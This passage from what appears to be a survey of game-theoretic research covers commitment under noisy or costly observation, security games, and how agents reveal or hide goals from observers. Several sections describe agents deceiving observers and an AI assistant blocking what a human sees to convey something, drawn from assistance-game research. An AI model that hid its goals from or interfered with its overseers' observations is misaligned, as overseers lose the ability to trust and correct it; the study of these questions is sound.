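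Bagwell's first step can also fail when the leader knows something the follower doesn't, a case that *The Value of Commitment with Imperfect Observability and Private Information* reconsiders. If a firm's output depends on costs that only it knows, a competitor can know the firm's strategy without knowing how much it has produced. A noisy signal of its output is then informative even if the firm never randomises.

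### What people did when the signal was noisy

Huck and Müller tested the two predictions on students in Berlin. The payoffs, in German marks, gave players the same incentives as Bagwell's. If both players chose S, the leader earned 4.80 and the follower 2.40; if both chose C, the leader earned 3.20 and the follower 4.80. The leader earned 6.40 by choosing C when the follower chose S, and 1.60 by choosing S when the follower chose C.

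In the sessions with noise, leaders wrote their choice on a sticker inside an envelope and then drew one of 100 numbered chips. The number determined whether the experimenters wrote the true choice or the false one on the outside of the envelope. Followers saw only the outside before choosing, and opened the envelope afterwards. Players kept the same role throughout but never met the same opponent twice.

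| Chance of a wrong signal | Leaders | Chose S in the first round | Chose S in the last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 15 | 14 |
| 1% | 20 | 13 | 19 |
| 10%, five rounds | 20 | 7 | 14 |
| 10%, ten rounds | 11 | 3 | 9 |

In the first round, 10% noise made leaders much less willing to choose S, as Bagwell's argument suggests, but most of them came to choose it as they gained experience. With 1% noise, more leaders chose S in the last round than with no noise. Huck and Müller suspect that players without noise got bored with such a simple game and sometimes changed their choice for variety.

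Followers also departed from Bagwell's pure equilibrium, in which they always play C. In the sessions with noise, followers who saw S chose C only about 8% of the time. Huck and Müller explain that followers mostly took the signal to be the leader's real choice, and leaders learned to rely on this. The published article, *Perfect versus imperfect observability* (2000), reports four versions of the game and also finds no support for Bagwell's result among experienced players.

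Followers had good reason to believe the signal. A follower who sees C does best to play C whenever leaders choose C more often than the signal is wrong. With 10% noise, leaders chose C in 49% of the five-round games and 29% of the ten-round games, so a C signal was usually correct. Bagwell's follower ignores the signal because it is already certain of the leader's choice, but these followers couldn't be certain.

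Huck and Müller conclude that experienced players may have been playing the mixed equilibrium of van Damme and Hurkens, but the evidence for this is weaker. In the last rounds, the number of leaders who chose S was statistically compatible with that equilibrium, but very few followers saw C. Over all rounds with 10% noise, followers who saw C chose S in only 10 of 84 cases, or 12%, while the mixed equilibrium requires 37.5%. Followers mostly acted as if they believed every signal, and when followers do that, S is the leader's better choice as long as the noise is below 25%.

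### When looking costs something

Sometimes a follower can see the leader's action perfectly but has to spend time or money to look. According to *The Fragility of Commitment*, having to spend even a little can have the same effect as Bagwell's noise. In many standard games, both parties' equilibrium payoffs are the same as if the follower couldn't look at all. A follower who is certain what the leader will do won't spend anything to confirm it. The leader can then change its action without the follower noticing, so it gains nothing from committing.

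Vardy (2004), in *The value of commitment in Stackelberg games with observation costs*, analyses the same problem. In Bagwell's game, a mixed equilibrium can again preserve the leader's advantage. Suppose the follower loses $k$ points by looking, where $k$ is less than one half. In this equilibrium, the leader plays S with probability $1-k$. The follower looks half the time and replies to what it sees, and otherwise plays S without looking.

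Looking helps the follower only when the leader has played C, because the follower can then reply with C and get 4 points instead of 3. The leader plays C with probability $k$, so looking gains the follower an average of $k$ points, which equals the points deducted for looking. The leader gets 5 from playing S. If it plays C, it gets 4 when the follower looks and 6 when it doesn't, which also averages 5 because the follower looks half the time. The leader therefore gets the full value of commitment even though the follower doesn't always look.

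This works because the leader is indifferent between two actions. If firms can choose any quantity and the price falls linearly as total output rises, the leader has a single best quantity, however likely the follower is to look. The leader therefore won't randomise, so the follower has nothing to learn by paying to look, and the leader loses its advantage.

*An experimental study of commitment in Stackelberg games with observation costs* (Morgan and Várdy, 2004) tested the question in the laboratory. How often followers pay to see the leader's move can help distinguish the equilibria. With Bagwell's payoffs, followers never pay to look in the pure equilibrium but do so half the time in the mixed one, however small the cost.

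*The Fragility of Commitment* also finds that commitment regains its value if the players are not fully rational. One of its models is *quantal-response equilibrium*, in which players sometimes make mistakes, but make a mistake less often the more it would reduce their payoff. Because the leader might make a mistake, the follower has a reason to look at what the leader did.

The value of commitment also depends on what the follower can pay to see. *The Value of Commitment in Contests and Tournaments when Observation is Costly* compares contests with tournaments. In a contest, the follower can pay to see the leader's effort, but not how effective it was. In a tournament, it can pay to see how effective the effort was, but not the effort itself. In contests, any cost of looking removes the value of commitment completely, because the follower can work out the leader's effort in advance. But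 if luck affects how effective the effort is, the follower can't work out its effectiveness in advance.

An observer has more reason to pay when the agent is trying to be unpredictable, as in matching pennies. *Sequential Equilibria in a Class of Infinite Extensive Form Games* (Greinecker, Meier and Podczeck, 2026) describes a version in which the observer, Ann, guesses the choice of the agent, Bob. She loses a point for a wrong guess and can pay any amount from 0 to 1. Any payment above zero shows her Bob's choice.

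This game has no Nash equilibrium. Whatever positive amount Ann spends, she would do better to spend less. If she spends nothing, Bob can make her guess wrong half the time, so she would do better to spend a little. Fixing the amount solves the problem. If looking always takes 0.1 points, for example, Ann spends them and is never wrong. Similar reasoning applies to an observer deciding whether to spend resources simulating a software agent.

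### When only part of the behaviour is visible

A leader doesn't have to announce a mixed strategy for others to learn it. *Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment* (Conitzer, 2016) describes a defender who chooses each day what to protect while an attacker watches for a time before acting. The defender can build a reputation for how it randomises, but only over choices that the attacker can tell apart. If a guard stands either at a visible post or at one of two hidden ones, the attacker can learn how often the guard uses the visible post but not how the guard divides the remaining time between the hidden ones.

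Conitzer therefore groups together the leader's actions that look the same to the follower. The leader can commit to how often it picks from each group. Within a group, it will always pick an action that does best against the follower's strategy, because the follower can't see which one it picked.

| | Follower plays A | Follower plays B |
|---|---|---|
| Leader plays a | 7, 0 | 2, 1 |
| Leader plays b | 6, 1 | 0, 0 |
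| Leader plays c | 5, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Leader plays d | 4, 1 | 1, 0 |

If the follower sees nothing, the leader plays a, which is its best action against either reply. The follower replies with B, and the leader gets 2. If the follower can learn the leader's whole mixed strategy, the leader can commit to playing a and b half the time each. The follower is then indifferent between A and B, and if it plays A, the leader averages 6.5.

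Now suppose the follower can't tell a from b, or c from d. The leader can no longer promise to play b, because it would secretly play a instead. Its best option is to play a and d half the time each, while the follower mixes evenly between A and B. The leader averages 4.5 from a and 2.5 from d, or 3.5 overall. It would rather play a every time, but the follower would notice. Secretly replacing d with c wouldn't help, because c also averages 2.5.

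The value of visibility can change suddenly. One of Conitzer's proofs uses a family of games that can be read as one guard defending, say, 100 sites. The attacker gets 0 for attacking the guarded site, 0.505 for attacking any other site and 0.5 for staying away. The defender gets almost 1 if the attacker stays away and almost 0 otherwise, and slightly prefers to guard higher-numbered sites.

If the attacker can learn how often the guard is at each site, the defender can guard every site equally often. An attack then succeeds 99% of the time and earns an average of 0.49995, so the attacker stays away. But if the attacker can't tell whether the guard is at site 7 or site 8, the defender will never guard site 7, because it slightly prefers guarding site 8 and the attacker can't see the difference. The attacker knows this and attacks site 7, so the defender loses nearly everything even though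 the attacker can't distinguish between just two of the sites.

A little visibility can be equally valuable. In another of Conitzer's constructions, the follower can visit one of several places or stay at home, and wants to avoid the leader. The leader mainly wants the follower to go out, but would gain slightly more by meeting it. If the follower sees nothing, it stays at home because it expects the leader to try to find it, and the leader gets 0. If the leader can visibly keep away from even one group of places, the follower can safely go there, and the leader gets almost the maximum.

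These games are extreme by design. Conitzer also simulated 1,000 games with random payoffs for each combination of game size and number of groups. Most of the benefit of full visibility came from dividing the leader's actions into two groups instead of one, which let the follower see something.

The leader in those simulations could also set up a trusted mediator that privately recommended an action to each party and later revealed what it had told the leader. In one of Conitzer's examples with partly visible actions, a mediator raises the leader's payoff from 1 to about 6.3. To get this benefit, the leader must make sure that it can't predict the follower. If it also learned what the mediator told the follower, it could choose whichever action in a group best exploited that recommendation. The follower would then have no reason to follow the recommendation, and the benefit would disappear.

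*The Limits of Limited Commitment* (2022) studies leaders that can't commit to a particular action but can rule out some sets of actions. With certain simple kinds of commitment, such a leader's payoff lies between what it would get with no commitment and with full commitment to an action, but with other kinds it can fall outside that range. The payoff depends more on which actions the leader can rule out than on how much commitment it has.

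## Not knowing whether one is watched, or by whom

An agent often has to choose a strategy without knowing much about its observer. It may not know whether the observer can see the strategy, whether the observer wants to help or harm it, or what the observer believes about it. Police who randomise their patrols, for example, can't be sure that anyone is recording them.

### Whether the observer can see the strategy

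A leader that is certain the follower will see its strategy should make the best commitment it can. If it is certain the follower won't, it can't influence the follower and should play a Nash equilibrium. *Solving Stackelberg Games with Uncertain Observability* (Korzhyk, Conitzer and Parr, 2011) studies a leader that is unsure. In the model, chance first determines whether the follower will see the leader's mixed strategy, and the probability that it will is $p_{\text{obs}}$. The leader then picks a mixed strategy without knowing the outcome. If the follower sees the strategy, it plays a best response to it. Otherwise, it has to rely on what it expects the leader to do. In both cases, the follower doesn't see the action the leader draws from the strategy. The follower knows whether it has seen the strategy, and what it sees is exact, unlike the signal in Bagwell's model, which might be wrong.

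In the previous section's game, the leader chose Up or Down and could earn 2.5 points by committing to an even mixture. Against any given reply, Up earns the leader one point more than Down, so mixing evenly earns half a point less than always playing Up. But a follower who sees the even mixture plays Right instead of Left, which earns the leader two more points. If $p_{\text{obs}}$ is the chance of being seen, the mixture is better when $2p_{\text{obs}} > \tfrac12$, or when that chance is more than one in four. A follower who can't see replies the same way to both strategies, so which reply it gives doesn't affect the comparison.

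Korzhyk and colleagues use a game with a stranger solution. The leader's payoff again comes first.

| | Far left | Left | Right | Far right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 9, 10 | 0, 9 | 1, 8 | 10, 0 |
| Down | 10, 0 | 1, 8 | 0, 9 | 9, 10 |

If the follower can't see the leader's strategy, the only equilibrium is for the leader to mix evenly between Up and Down and the follower to mix evenly between Left and Right. The leader's average payoff is then 0.5.

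If the follower can see it, the leader should lean heavily one way. Suppose it plays Up with probability $q$. The follower expects $10q$ points from Far left and $8+q$ from Left, so it is willing to play Far left once $q$ reaches 8/9. The leader then averages

$$\tfrac89 \times 9 + \tfrac19 \times 10 \approx 9.11$$

This strategy, "mostly Up", has a mirror image, "mostly Down", which earns the same amount by drawing the follower to Far right.

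Even when $p_{\text{obs}} = 0.99$, always using mostly Up isn't an equilibrium. A follower who couldn't see the leader's strategy would expect mostly Up and play Far left, so the leader could gain by changing to mostly Down. In the 99% of cases where the follower saw the change, it would reply with Far right, and the leader would still average 9.11. In the other 1%, the follower would keep playing Far left, and the leader would average 9.89.

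In the only equilibrium, the leader tosses a fair coin to choose between mostly Up and mostly Down. A follower who can't see which one it chose then faces Up and Down equally often and mixes evenly between Left and Right. The leader averages $0.99 \times 9.11 + 0.01 \times 0.5 \approx 9.03$. If the leader could convince everyone that it would always use mostly Up, it would get 9.11.

The same reasoning works for any probability strictly between 0 and 1, so in this game the leader doesn't need to know how likely the follower is to see its strategy. Its average payoff rises in a straight line from 0.5 towards 9.11 as that probability grows.

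### A lottery over mixed strategies

A leader who uses a fair coin to choose between mostly Up and mostly Down plays Up half the time overall. To a follower who can't see, this is the same as a single coin toss between Up and Down. But if the leader used the single toss, a follower who can see would face an even mixture and reply with Left or Right, so the leader would average only 0.5.

The lottery works because the leader first draws a mixed strategy and then draws an action from it, and a follower who can see learns the result of the first draw before replying. Each mixed strategy is lopsided enough to make that follower choose one of the extreme replies. The usual rule for combining two draws into a single set of odds applies only if nobody can act between them. A security service could do something similar by choosing one of two patrol plans at the start of the year, each randomised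 from day to day. Someone who watched for months would learn the odds in the current plan, while someone who never watched would know only the average of the two.

The leader has infinitely many mixed strategies, so a computer can't find such equilibria by listing them all. Korzhyk and colleagues' algorithm starts with a short list and solves the game as if the leader could use only those strategies. It then holds fixed what the follower does when it can't see the leader's strategy, and searches every mixed strategy for the leader's best reply. If none beats what the leader already gets, the solution is an equilibrium of the full game. Otherwise, the algorithm adds the better strategy to the list and solves the game again.

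The search is difficult because a follower who can see the leader's strategy will change its reply as that strategy changes. The algorithm therefore takes the follower's actions one at a time. For each action, it finds the leader's best mixed strategy among those that make that action the follower's best response. Each of these problems is a *linear program*, a kind of optimisation problem that computers solve quickly. The best of the strategies found is the leader's best reply.

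In the game above with $p_{\text{obs}} = 0.99$, the list begins with "always Up" and "always Down". The search first adds "mostly Up". In the next solution, the leader always uses "mostly Up", and a follower who can't see plays Left. Given that response, "mostly Down" does slightly better, 9.03 instead of 9.02, so the search adds it too. The third solution is the coin toss between "mostly Up" and "mostly Down", and the search finds nothing that improves on it.

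The algorithm always finishes because each linear program returns a corner of the region it searches, and there are only finitely many corners. Korzhyk and colleagues also prove that the leader never needs to randomise over more mixed strategies than it has actions. In their simulated games with 15 actions per player, the algorithm took only a few rounds, and the leader very rarely had to randomise over mixed strategies.

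In practice, $p_{\text{obs}}$ is hard to estimate. A rough estimate is enough when the solution stays the same over a wide range of probabilities, as it does in both games above. This is sometimes the case, but Korzhyk and colleagues found that it depends on the type of game. They leave open what a leader should do when it can partly control whether the follower sees its strategy.

### When the doubt does no harm

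In some games, the best commitment is also a Nash equilibrium strategy, so the leader can use it whether or not the follower can see it. Yin, Korzhyk and colleagues (2010), in *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games*, showed that this holds for a large class of *security games*, in which a defender assigns guards to targets and an attacker picks a target. Each side's payoff depends only on which target the attacker picks and whether it is guarded. Guarding that target always helps the defender and hurts the attacker. Police at Los Angeles airport have used a program based on such a game since 2007.

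Suppose one guard has to protect two sites, A and B. An attack on the guarded site earns nothing and does no damage. If A is unguarded, an attack there earns the attacker 2 points and the defender loses 1. If B is unguarded, an attack there earns the attacker 1 point and the defender loses 3. If the guard is at A with probability $c$, the attacker expects $2(1-c)$ from attacking A and $c$ from attacking B. These are equal when $c = \tfrac23$.

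An attacker who can see the probability $c$ that the defender guards A will attack A if $c$ is below $\tfrac23$ and B if it is above. Lowering $c$ from $\tfrac23$ makes attacks on A succeed more often, and raising it sends the attacker to B, where the defender loses more, so the best commitment is $c = \tfrac23$. The equilibrium is the same when the attacker can't see $c$. If the attacker expected $c$ to be higher than $\tfrac23$, it would attack B, and the defender would want to move the guard there. If it expected $c$ to be lower, it would attack A, and the defender would want to guard A.

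The defender should guard the sites in the same way whether or not they are seen, but being seen changes how much they lose. With commitment, the attacker is indifferent between the sites and, by the usual assumption about ties, attacks A, so the defender loses 1/3 of a point on average. Without commitment, the attacker has to mix between the sites, and the defender loses 3/4 of a point on average.

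*Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2011), an extended version of the same work, gives the general condition under which the guard's best commitment is also a Nash strategy. If a guard can cover some set of targets, the guard must also be able to cover any smaller part of that set. A checkpoint that covers one terminal meets this condition. An air marshal who has to return on a second flight may not, because the marshal can't protect only the first. In simulated games where the condition failed, the best commitment was still nearly always a Nash strategy. When the attacker could hit several targets at once, though, it wasn't a Nash strategy in many games.

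The earlier example of a guard with 100 sites falls outside this class because the guard slightly preferred some sites even if nobody attacked. That was enough to make the guard's strategy depend on what the attacker could see.

### Whose side the observer is on

An agent may know that someone is watching it but not whether to help or hinder them. Suppose it has two actions and plays its favourite with probability $q$, which is at least one half. The observer knows the policy and guesses the favourite, so it is right with probability $q$. With probability $f$, the observer is a friend, and the agent gets 1 point if the guess is right. Otherwise it is a foe, and the agent gets 1 point if the guess is wrong. The agent averages

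$$fq + (1-f)(1-q) = (1-f) + (2f-1)\,q$$

If $f$ is more than one half, this rises with $q$, so the agent should always play its favourite. If $f$ is less than one half, it should mix evenly. A compromise, such as playing the favourite 75% of the time, never does better than both of these strategies.

An agent that knew whether its observer was a friend or a foe could be fully predictable to a friend, earning 1 point, and randomize evenly against a foe, earning 1/2. The gain from finding out is largest when friend and foe are equally likely.

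| Chance that the observer is a friend | Best average without knowing | Average if the agent finds out | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| 25% | 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.125 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0.875 | 0.125 |
| 90% | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

The switch comes at one half only because evading a foe is worth as much as being understood by a friend. If it were worth nine times as much, the agent should be predictable only when it is more than 90% sure that the observer is a friend.

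The agent may be able to find out by experiment whether the observer is a friend or a foe. It learns nothing by mixing evenly, because it averages half a point with either. If it instead commits to one action for a single round, the observer will guess right, and the score will show which it is. With a 10% chance of a friend, the agent loses an average of 0.4 points in this trial but gains an average of 0.05 in every later round from knowing the answer, so the trial is worthwhile if more than eight rounds will follow. However, a foe could spoil the trial by deliberately guessing wrong.

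An agent that shares a secret with its friend can do as well as one that knows who is watching. If the two have agreed on a list of random moves that no foe has seen, the friend can predict every move, while a foe is right only half the time. The agent then gets the averages in the third column.

### How friendly, and how hostile

Ortega and Legg treat friendliness as a matter of degree. In their lever game, the parameter $\beta$ is positive if the environment tends to put the reward on the lever the agent will pull, and negative if it tends to put it elsewhere. Suppose the agent thinks its environment is either friendly, with $\beta = 1$, or very hostile, with $\beta = -2$. Either environment would place the reward evenly by default. If the agent always pulls the same lever, their formula gives it about 0.73 points a round in the friendly environment and 0.12 in the hostile one. Choosing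 by coin toss earns 0.5 in either. So the agent should be about 62% sure the environment is friendly before it stops tossing a coin. If the hostile environment had $\beta = -1$, just over 50% would be enough.

Even an agent that knows its environment is friendly may need to know how much help to expect. Ortega and Legg calculated the best strategy for four levers with random payoffs. The lever with the highest average payoff (0.2) had the narrowest spread (a standard deviation of 1), while the one with the lowest average (−0.2) had a standard deviation of 2. When the environment was indifferent, the agent nearly always pulled the lever with the highest average. Hostile environments lowered the payoffs of whichever lever the agent favoured, so it had to randomise its choice. In friendly environments, it stuck to a single lever, but as $\beta$ increased it switched to levers with wider spreads.

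The switch happens because a friend can improve a variable payoff more easily than a steady one. If the payoff follows a bell curve and the agent always pulls that lever, the formula raises the average by $\beta$ times the variance. The same amount of friendliness therefore adds four times as much to a lever with a standard deviation of 2 as to one with a standard deviation of 1.

Ortega and Legg also suggest a test for whether the environment has information about the agent's strategy. Suppose one agent pulls the first lever after tossing a coin, and another was always going to pull it. An environment with no information about their strategies can't treat them differently. The agent can therefore vary its strategy and measure the mutual information between the strategy and the environment's choice, given the action it took. If this is above zero, the environment must have information about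 the strategy. The test needs many rounds, and the environment's attitude has to stay the same throughout.

### Training an agent for one side or the other

Strouse and colleagues assume that Alice knows from the start whether Bob is a friend or a foe. Her reward favours sharing her goal with a friend and hiding it from a foe. She trains alone and doesn't need to know anything else about him.

In the first task, Alice has to reach either the top-left or the top-right corner of a five-by-five grid. She turns left or right at once when trained to share her goal, and goes up as far as she can before turning when trained to hide it. Both routes are as short as possible. Strouse and colleagues then trained Bob to reach the same corner by watching her. He took about 30% longer when she hid her goal. When her reward had no term for information, she mixed the two styles more or less by accident,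 and Bob's results fell in between, though closer to those he got when she shared her goal.

Hiding her goal slows Alice down in the second task, a race to one of two doors. She can pick up a key that fits only her door, or go further for a master key that opens both. Bob has a shorter path, so he wins if he learns early which door it is. When Alice shared her goal, he beat or tied with her almost every time. When she was trained to hide it, she learned to fetch the master key in about half of the training runs. Bob then trained against those versions of her, and he beat or tied with them much less than half the time. Strouse and colleagues note that Tsitsiklis and Xu (2018) derived a general trade-off between an agent's delay in reaching a goal and an adversary's ability to predict that goal.

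If Alice were unsure whether Bob was a friend, she could average the two versions of her reward. This multiplies the weight on information by $2f-1$, where $f$ is again the chance of a friend. At $f = 1/2$ the weight is zero, and Alice would take the route with the highest ordinary reward.

Alice's way of hiding her goal still works if Bob knows about it. She goes straight up whichever goal she has, so he can't infer the goal from those steps, however well he understands her. In the experiments, he had trained against her and knew her habits.

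### What the observer believes about the agent

Other ways of misleading an observer work only if the observer suspects nothing. Lepers and colleagues (2025) describe how their method could help an agent hide its goal, but they have to assume that the observer doesn't know the agent may be trying to trick her. They write that dropping this assumption would typically require game theory, which they leave aside. Even in their scenarios where the agent acts for the observer's benefit, the observer doesn't know it.

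An observer can learn more from the same behaviour when it realises that the agent is trying to help. Suppose a robot is going either to X, three cells to the right and three up, or to Z, directly above it, and its first step is up. A robot going to Z always starts this way, while one that picks a shortest route to X at random does so half the time. If the two goals were equally likely beforehand, an observer who knows only this will now give Z a probability of 2/3. An observer who also knows that the robot is trying to reveal its goal can be certain that it is going to Z, because a robot going to X would have stepped to the right to make that clear.

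Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024), in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, study a similar difference between observers. In their games, a human and an AI assistant want the same outcome, but only the human knows exactly what it is. A naive human takes what she sees at face value. If a thermometer reads 37 degrees, she assumes the temperature is 37 degrees, even if the assistant could have changed the reading to tell her something.

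A human who knows the assistant's policy can do better. Her beliefs will be *calibrated*, meaning that things she considers 70% likely are true 70% of the time. Emmons and colleagues show that this holds even if the assistant blocks some of what she would otherwise see. The missing information may make her less certain, but it won't make her systematically wrong. She only needs to know how common each possible policy is. For example, suppose there are two equally likely destinations, and 70% of robots step towards theirs while 30% step away from it to mislead. An observer who sees a robot step towards X should give X a probability of 0.7.

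Emmons and colleagues prove that an assistant that fully shares the human's aims must sometimes block a signal to convey something more important. An assistant that can't speak might cover a fuel gauge to warn a driver that the road ahead is closed. The driver loses the fuel reading either way, but gets the warning only if they know what the covered gauge means.

### Where to stop reasoning about each other

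Against an opponent, each new suspicion can reverse the best move. Suppose an agent is equally likely to be going to X or Y, and gets 1 point if the observer sees its first step and guesses the wrong destination. *Level-k reasoning* starts with a simple, unsuspecting player and assumes that each further player reasons exactly one step beyond the last.

| Level | Player | What it does |
|---|---|---|
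| 0 | Agent | Steps towards its destination |
| 1 | Observer | Believes the step |
| 2 | Agent | Steps away from its destination |
| 3 | Observer | Assumes the step is misleading |
| 4 | Agent | Steps towards its destination |

The level-4 agent behaves just like the level-0 agent, so the sequence repeats. The level-2 agent always fools the level-1 observer but never the level-3 observer. Reasoning further than necessary doesn't help, since the level-4 agent gains nothing against a level-1 observer. To use this method, an agent has to know how many levels the observer reasons through and how the observer thinks an unsuspecting agent behaves.

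An equilibrium ends the regress differently, because further suspicion gives neither side a reason to change. If the agent tosses a coin to choose its first step, the observer learns nothing from that step and is wrong half the time. If the observer is equally likely to believe what it sees or assume the opposite, the agent can't gain by choosing that step any other way.

Flipping a coin earns an average of half a point against observers at every level, but an agent that knows something about the observer may do better. If it thinks there is a 70% chance that the observer will believe its step, stepping the wrong way earns an average of 0.7. It doesn't need to randomise, because this observer's beliefs won't change with the agent's policy. But if the estimate is wrong and only 30% of observers are so trusting, the same step earns an average of 0.3.

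When the observer is a friend, the levels of reasoning don't cycle. For example, the robot took a corridor two steps longer than the way across an empty room because an observer who expected a shortest route would make fewer errors there. An observer one level higher expects the corridor and makes no errors, so the robot has no reason to change.

But the result depends on where the reasoning started. If the observer expected the robot to cross the room by always following the same wall, the observer would also make no errors, and the robot would save two steps. Both arrangements are equilibria, just as both cafés are in the meeting game. Experience may lead people to the one with the shorter route, as some participants in the maze experiment seem to have learned that a robot always settled ties in the same way.

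Ortega and Legg's equilibrium also starts from what each side would do by default, but it limits how strongly each can react. They note that the agent and the environment are symmetrical, because a capable agent seems to anticipate the environment just as a reactive environment seems to anticipate the agent. Each therefore adjusts its default strategy in response to the other's adjustments until both stop changing. In one of their examples, the agent pulls the first lever 90% of the time by default, and the environment puts the reward behind the second lever 90% of the time. If the environment is strongly hostile and the agent reacts just as strongly, solving their equations shows that the agent pulls the first lever about 42% of the time, close to an even mixture. If the environment is equally strongly friendly, the equations have a solution in which both sides almost always choose the first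 lever and another in which both almost always choose the second.

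## Observers who learn from past behaviour

In the models of commitment so far, the follower either saw the leader's mixed strategy exactly or saw nothing of it. Someone who crosses the same road every day has partial information, because they remember how often a self-driving car has stopped but don't know the rule it follows. In *When Should a Leader Act Suboptimally?*, Karabag, Smith and colleagues study what a leader loses when the follower has to learn this way. Their model first appeared in *Encouraging Inferable Behavior for Autonomy* (2023).

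The leader picks a mixed strategy $x$ before the first meeting and keeps it. At meeting $k$, the follower has seen $k-1$ actions. As in fictitious play, it responds as if their frequencies, $\hat x_k$, were the leader's strategy. Let $SR(x)$ be the leader's average payoff when the follower knows $x$, and $IR_k(x)$ its average at meeting $k$ when the follower has to estimate it. The *inferability gap* is the difference:

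$$SR(x) - IR_k(x)$$

### A car that stops about half the time

Karabag and colleagues illustrate the gap with a car and a pedestrian who wants to cross in front of it. The car's payoff comes first.

| | Pedestrian waits | Pedestrian crosses |
|---|---|---|
| Car stops | 0, 2 | 0, 1 |
| Car drives on | 2, 0 | −8, 1 |

The car has the right of way and gains 2 points by driving on while the pedestrian waits. If the pedestrian steps out, the car has to make an emergency stop and loses 8 points. The pedestrian most wants to wait and have the car stop, since crossing without waiting risks a fine.

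If the car stops with probability $p$, the pedestrian expects $2p$ points from waiting and 1 from crossing, so the pedestrian waits when $p$ is above one half. The car then averages $2(1-p)$ points per meeting. It does best by committing to stop slightly more than half the time, which earns it almost 1 point per meeting.

That only works if the pedestrian knows $p$. At the second meeting, the pedestrian has seen one action. If the car stopped, they wait and the car averages 1 point. If it drove on, they cross and the car averages −4. Each case is about equally likely, so the car averages −1.5, which is worse than the 0 it would get by always stopping.

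More generally, if the pedestrian waits with probability $W$, the car averages $(1-p)(10W-8)$. This average is positive only if the pedestrian waits more than 80% of the time. The table applies this formula to a pedestrian who waits whenever the car has stopped in most of the meetings so far.

| Car stops | Pedestrian knows the policy | Has seen 1 action | Has seen 11 | Has seen 51 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
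| 51% of the time | 0.98 | −1.42 | −1.34 | −1.19 |
| 60% | 0.80 | −0.80 | −0.19 | 0.51 |
| 75% | 0.50 | −0.13 | 0.41 | 0.50 |
| 90% | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Always | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If only the second meeting counts, the car's best choice is to stop 90% of the time. A car that expects many meetings can stop less often, but even after 51 meetings the pedestrian often misjudges a car that stops 51% of the time.

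The problem arises even when the observer doesn't count frequencies. Karabag and colleagues also consider a pedestrian who sorts cars into two types, those that stop 99% of the time and those that drive on 99% of the time. If a car stops slightly more than half the time, the pedestrian keeps switching it between the two types, and the car again averages about −1.5 at the second meeting.

A car can also look random without being random. It might always stop when it is more than a certain distance away, but a pedestrian who can't judge the distance will see a car that sometimes stops and sometimes doesn't.

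### Why less random strategies have smaller gaps

Karabag and colleagues measure how random a strategy is by its *stochasticity level*:

$$\nu(x) = \sqrt{\sum_i x_i(1-x_i)}$$

Here $x_i$ is the probability of action $i$. The level $\nu(x)$ is 0 for a car that always stops, 0.42 for one that stops 90% of the time and 0.71 for one that stops half the time. Unlike entropy, it relates directly to the follower's estimation error. If the leader draws each action independently, the average squared distance between $\hat x_k$ and $x$ is $\nu(x)^2/(k-1)$, so the average distance is at most $\nu(x)/\sqrt{k-1}$.

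Suppose an error in the estimate changes the follower's response by at most $L_f$ times the size of the error, and a change in the response changes the leader's payoff by at most $L_l$ times the size of the change. Multiplying these together gives

$$SR(x) - IR_k(x) \le L_l L_f\,\frac{\nu(x)}{\sqrt{k-1}}$$

The follower needs four times as many observations to halve this bound. For a deterministic leader, the bound is zero from the second meeting onwards, because one action reveals the whole strategy.

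The argument requires the follower's response to change smoothly, as it does under the softmax rule, so it doesn't work for a fully rational pedestrian, who switches abruptly from crossing to waiting when the estimate passes one half. For followers like this, Karabag and colleagues use the distance $d(x)$ from the leader's strategy to the nearest one that would change the follower's reply. The follower replies wrongly only if its estimate is off by at least $d(x)$, which happens with probability at most $\nu(x)/(d(x)\sqrt{k-1})$. If the leader's payoffs span 1 point, a wrong reply lowers the leader's payoff by at most 1 point, so the same bound applies to the gap.

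This bound favours the same strategies as the table, but it greatly overstates the loss. The car's payoffs span 10 points. When it stops 60% of the time and the pedestrian has seen 51 actions, the bound allows a gap of 6.9 points, but the actual gap is 0.29. Karabag and colleagues derive a second bound that falls exponentially with the number of meetings. It implies that the total loss from any strategy away from the threshold stays finite, however often the two meet.

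The best commitment is right next to the threshold, where a follower learns slowly. Karabag and colleagues demonstrate the slow learning with a simpler game. The pedestrian's payoffs are the same, but the car gets 1 point for driving on while the pedestrian waits and 0 otherwise. If the pedestrian knows the car's policy, the car can earn almost half a point.

To earn within $\varepsilon$ of that, the car can stop at most $\tfrac12+\varepsilon$ of the time. A short record of its behaviour will then look much like the record of a car that stops $\tfrac12-\varepsilon$ of the time, which the pedestrian shouldn't wait for. Telling the two apart takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ observations. Karabag and colleagues prove that the gap is at least $\varepsilon$ for roughly the first $1/(32\varepsilon^2)$ meetings when $\varepsilon$ is small. For $\varepsilon = 0.01$, their full formula guarantees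 a gap of at least 0.01 for about 250 meetings. If the car stops exactly 51% of the time and the pedestrian follows the majority of past actions, it takes about 10,000 meetings.

The leader could avoid the gap if it didn't have to draw each action independently. Suppose the car stops at the first two meetings and then alternates between driving on and stopping. Before every later meeting, the pedestrian will have seen the car stop more often than drive on, and will wait. The car then averages 1 point a meeting without any gap. But a pedestrian who noticed the pattern would cross whenever the car was about to drive on, and the car would lose 8 points each time. In *Efficient Stackelberg Strategies for Finitely Repeated Games*, Collina, Arunachaleswaran and Kearns study leaders that can commit to rules like this, where each action depends on what has happened so far.

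### When the follower's mistakes don't matter

The gap can be large only in games that mix common and opposing interests. Let $A$ and $B$ be the payoff tables of the leader and the follower. Karabag and colleagues split the game into a shared part, $(A+B)/2$, and an opposed part, $(A-B)/2$. Let $\alpha^c$ be the range of the numbers in the shared part and $\alpha^z$ the range in the opposed part. A zero-sum game has $\alpha^c = 0$, and a game in which both parties always get the same payoff has $\alpha^z = 0$.

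In a nearly zero-sum game, the leader can play the strategy that minimizes the highest payoff the follower can get. If the follower misjudges this strategy, it can only lower its own payoff, which mostly helps the leader. From the second meeting on, the leader can get within $2\alpha^c$ of the best payoff it could get against a follower who knew its strategy.

In a nearly cooperative game, the leader can always play its part in the follower's favourite outcome. The follower learns this from one action, and the leader's payoff is within $2\alpha^z$ of its best, provided the follower has a single favourite outcome.

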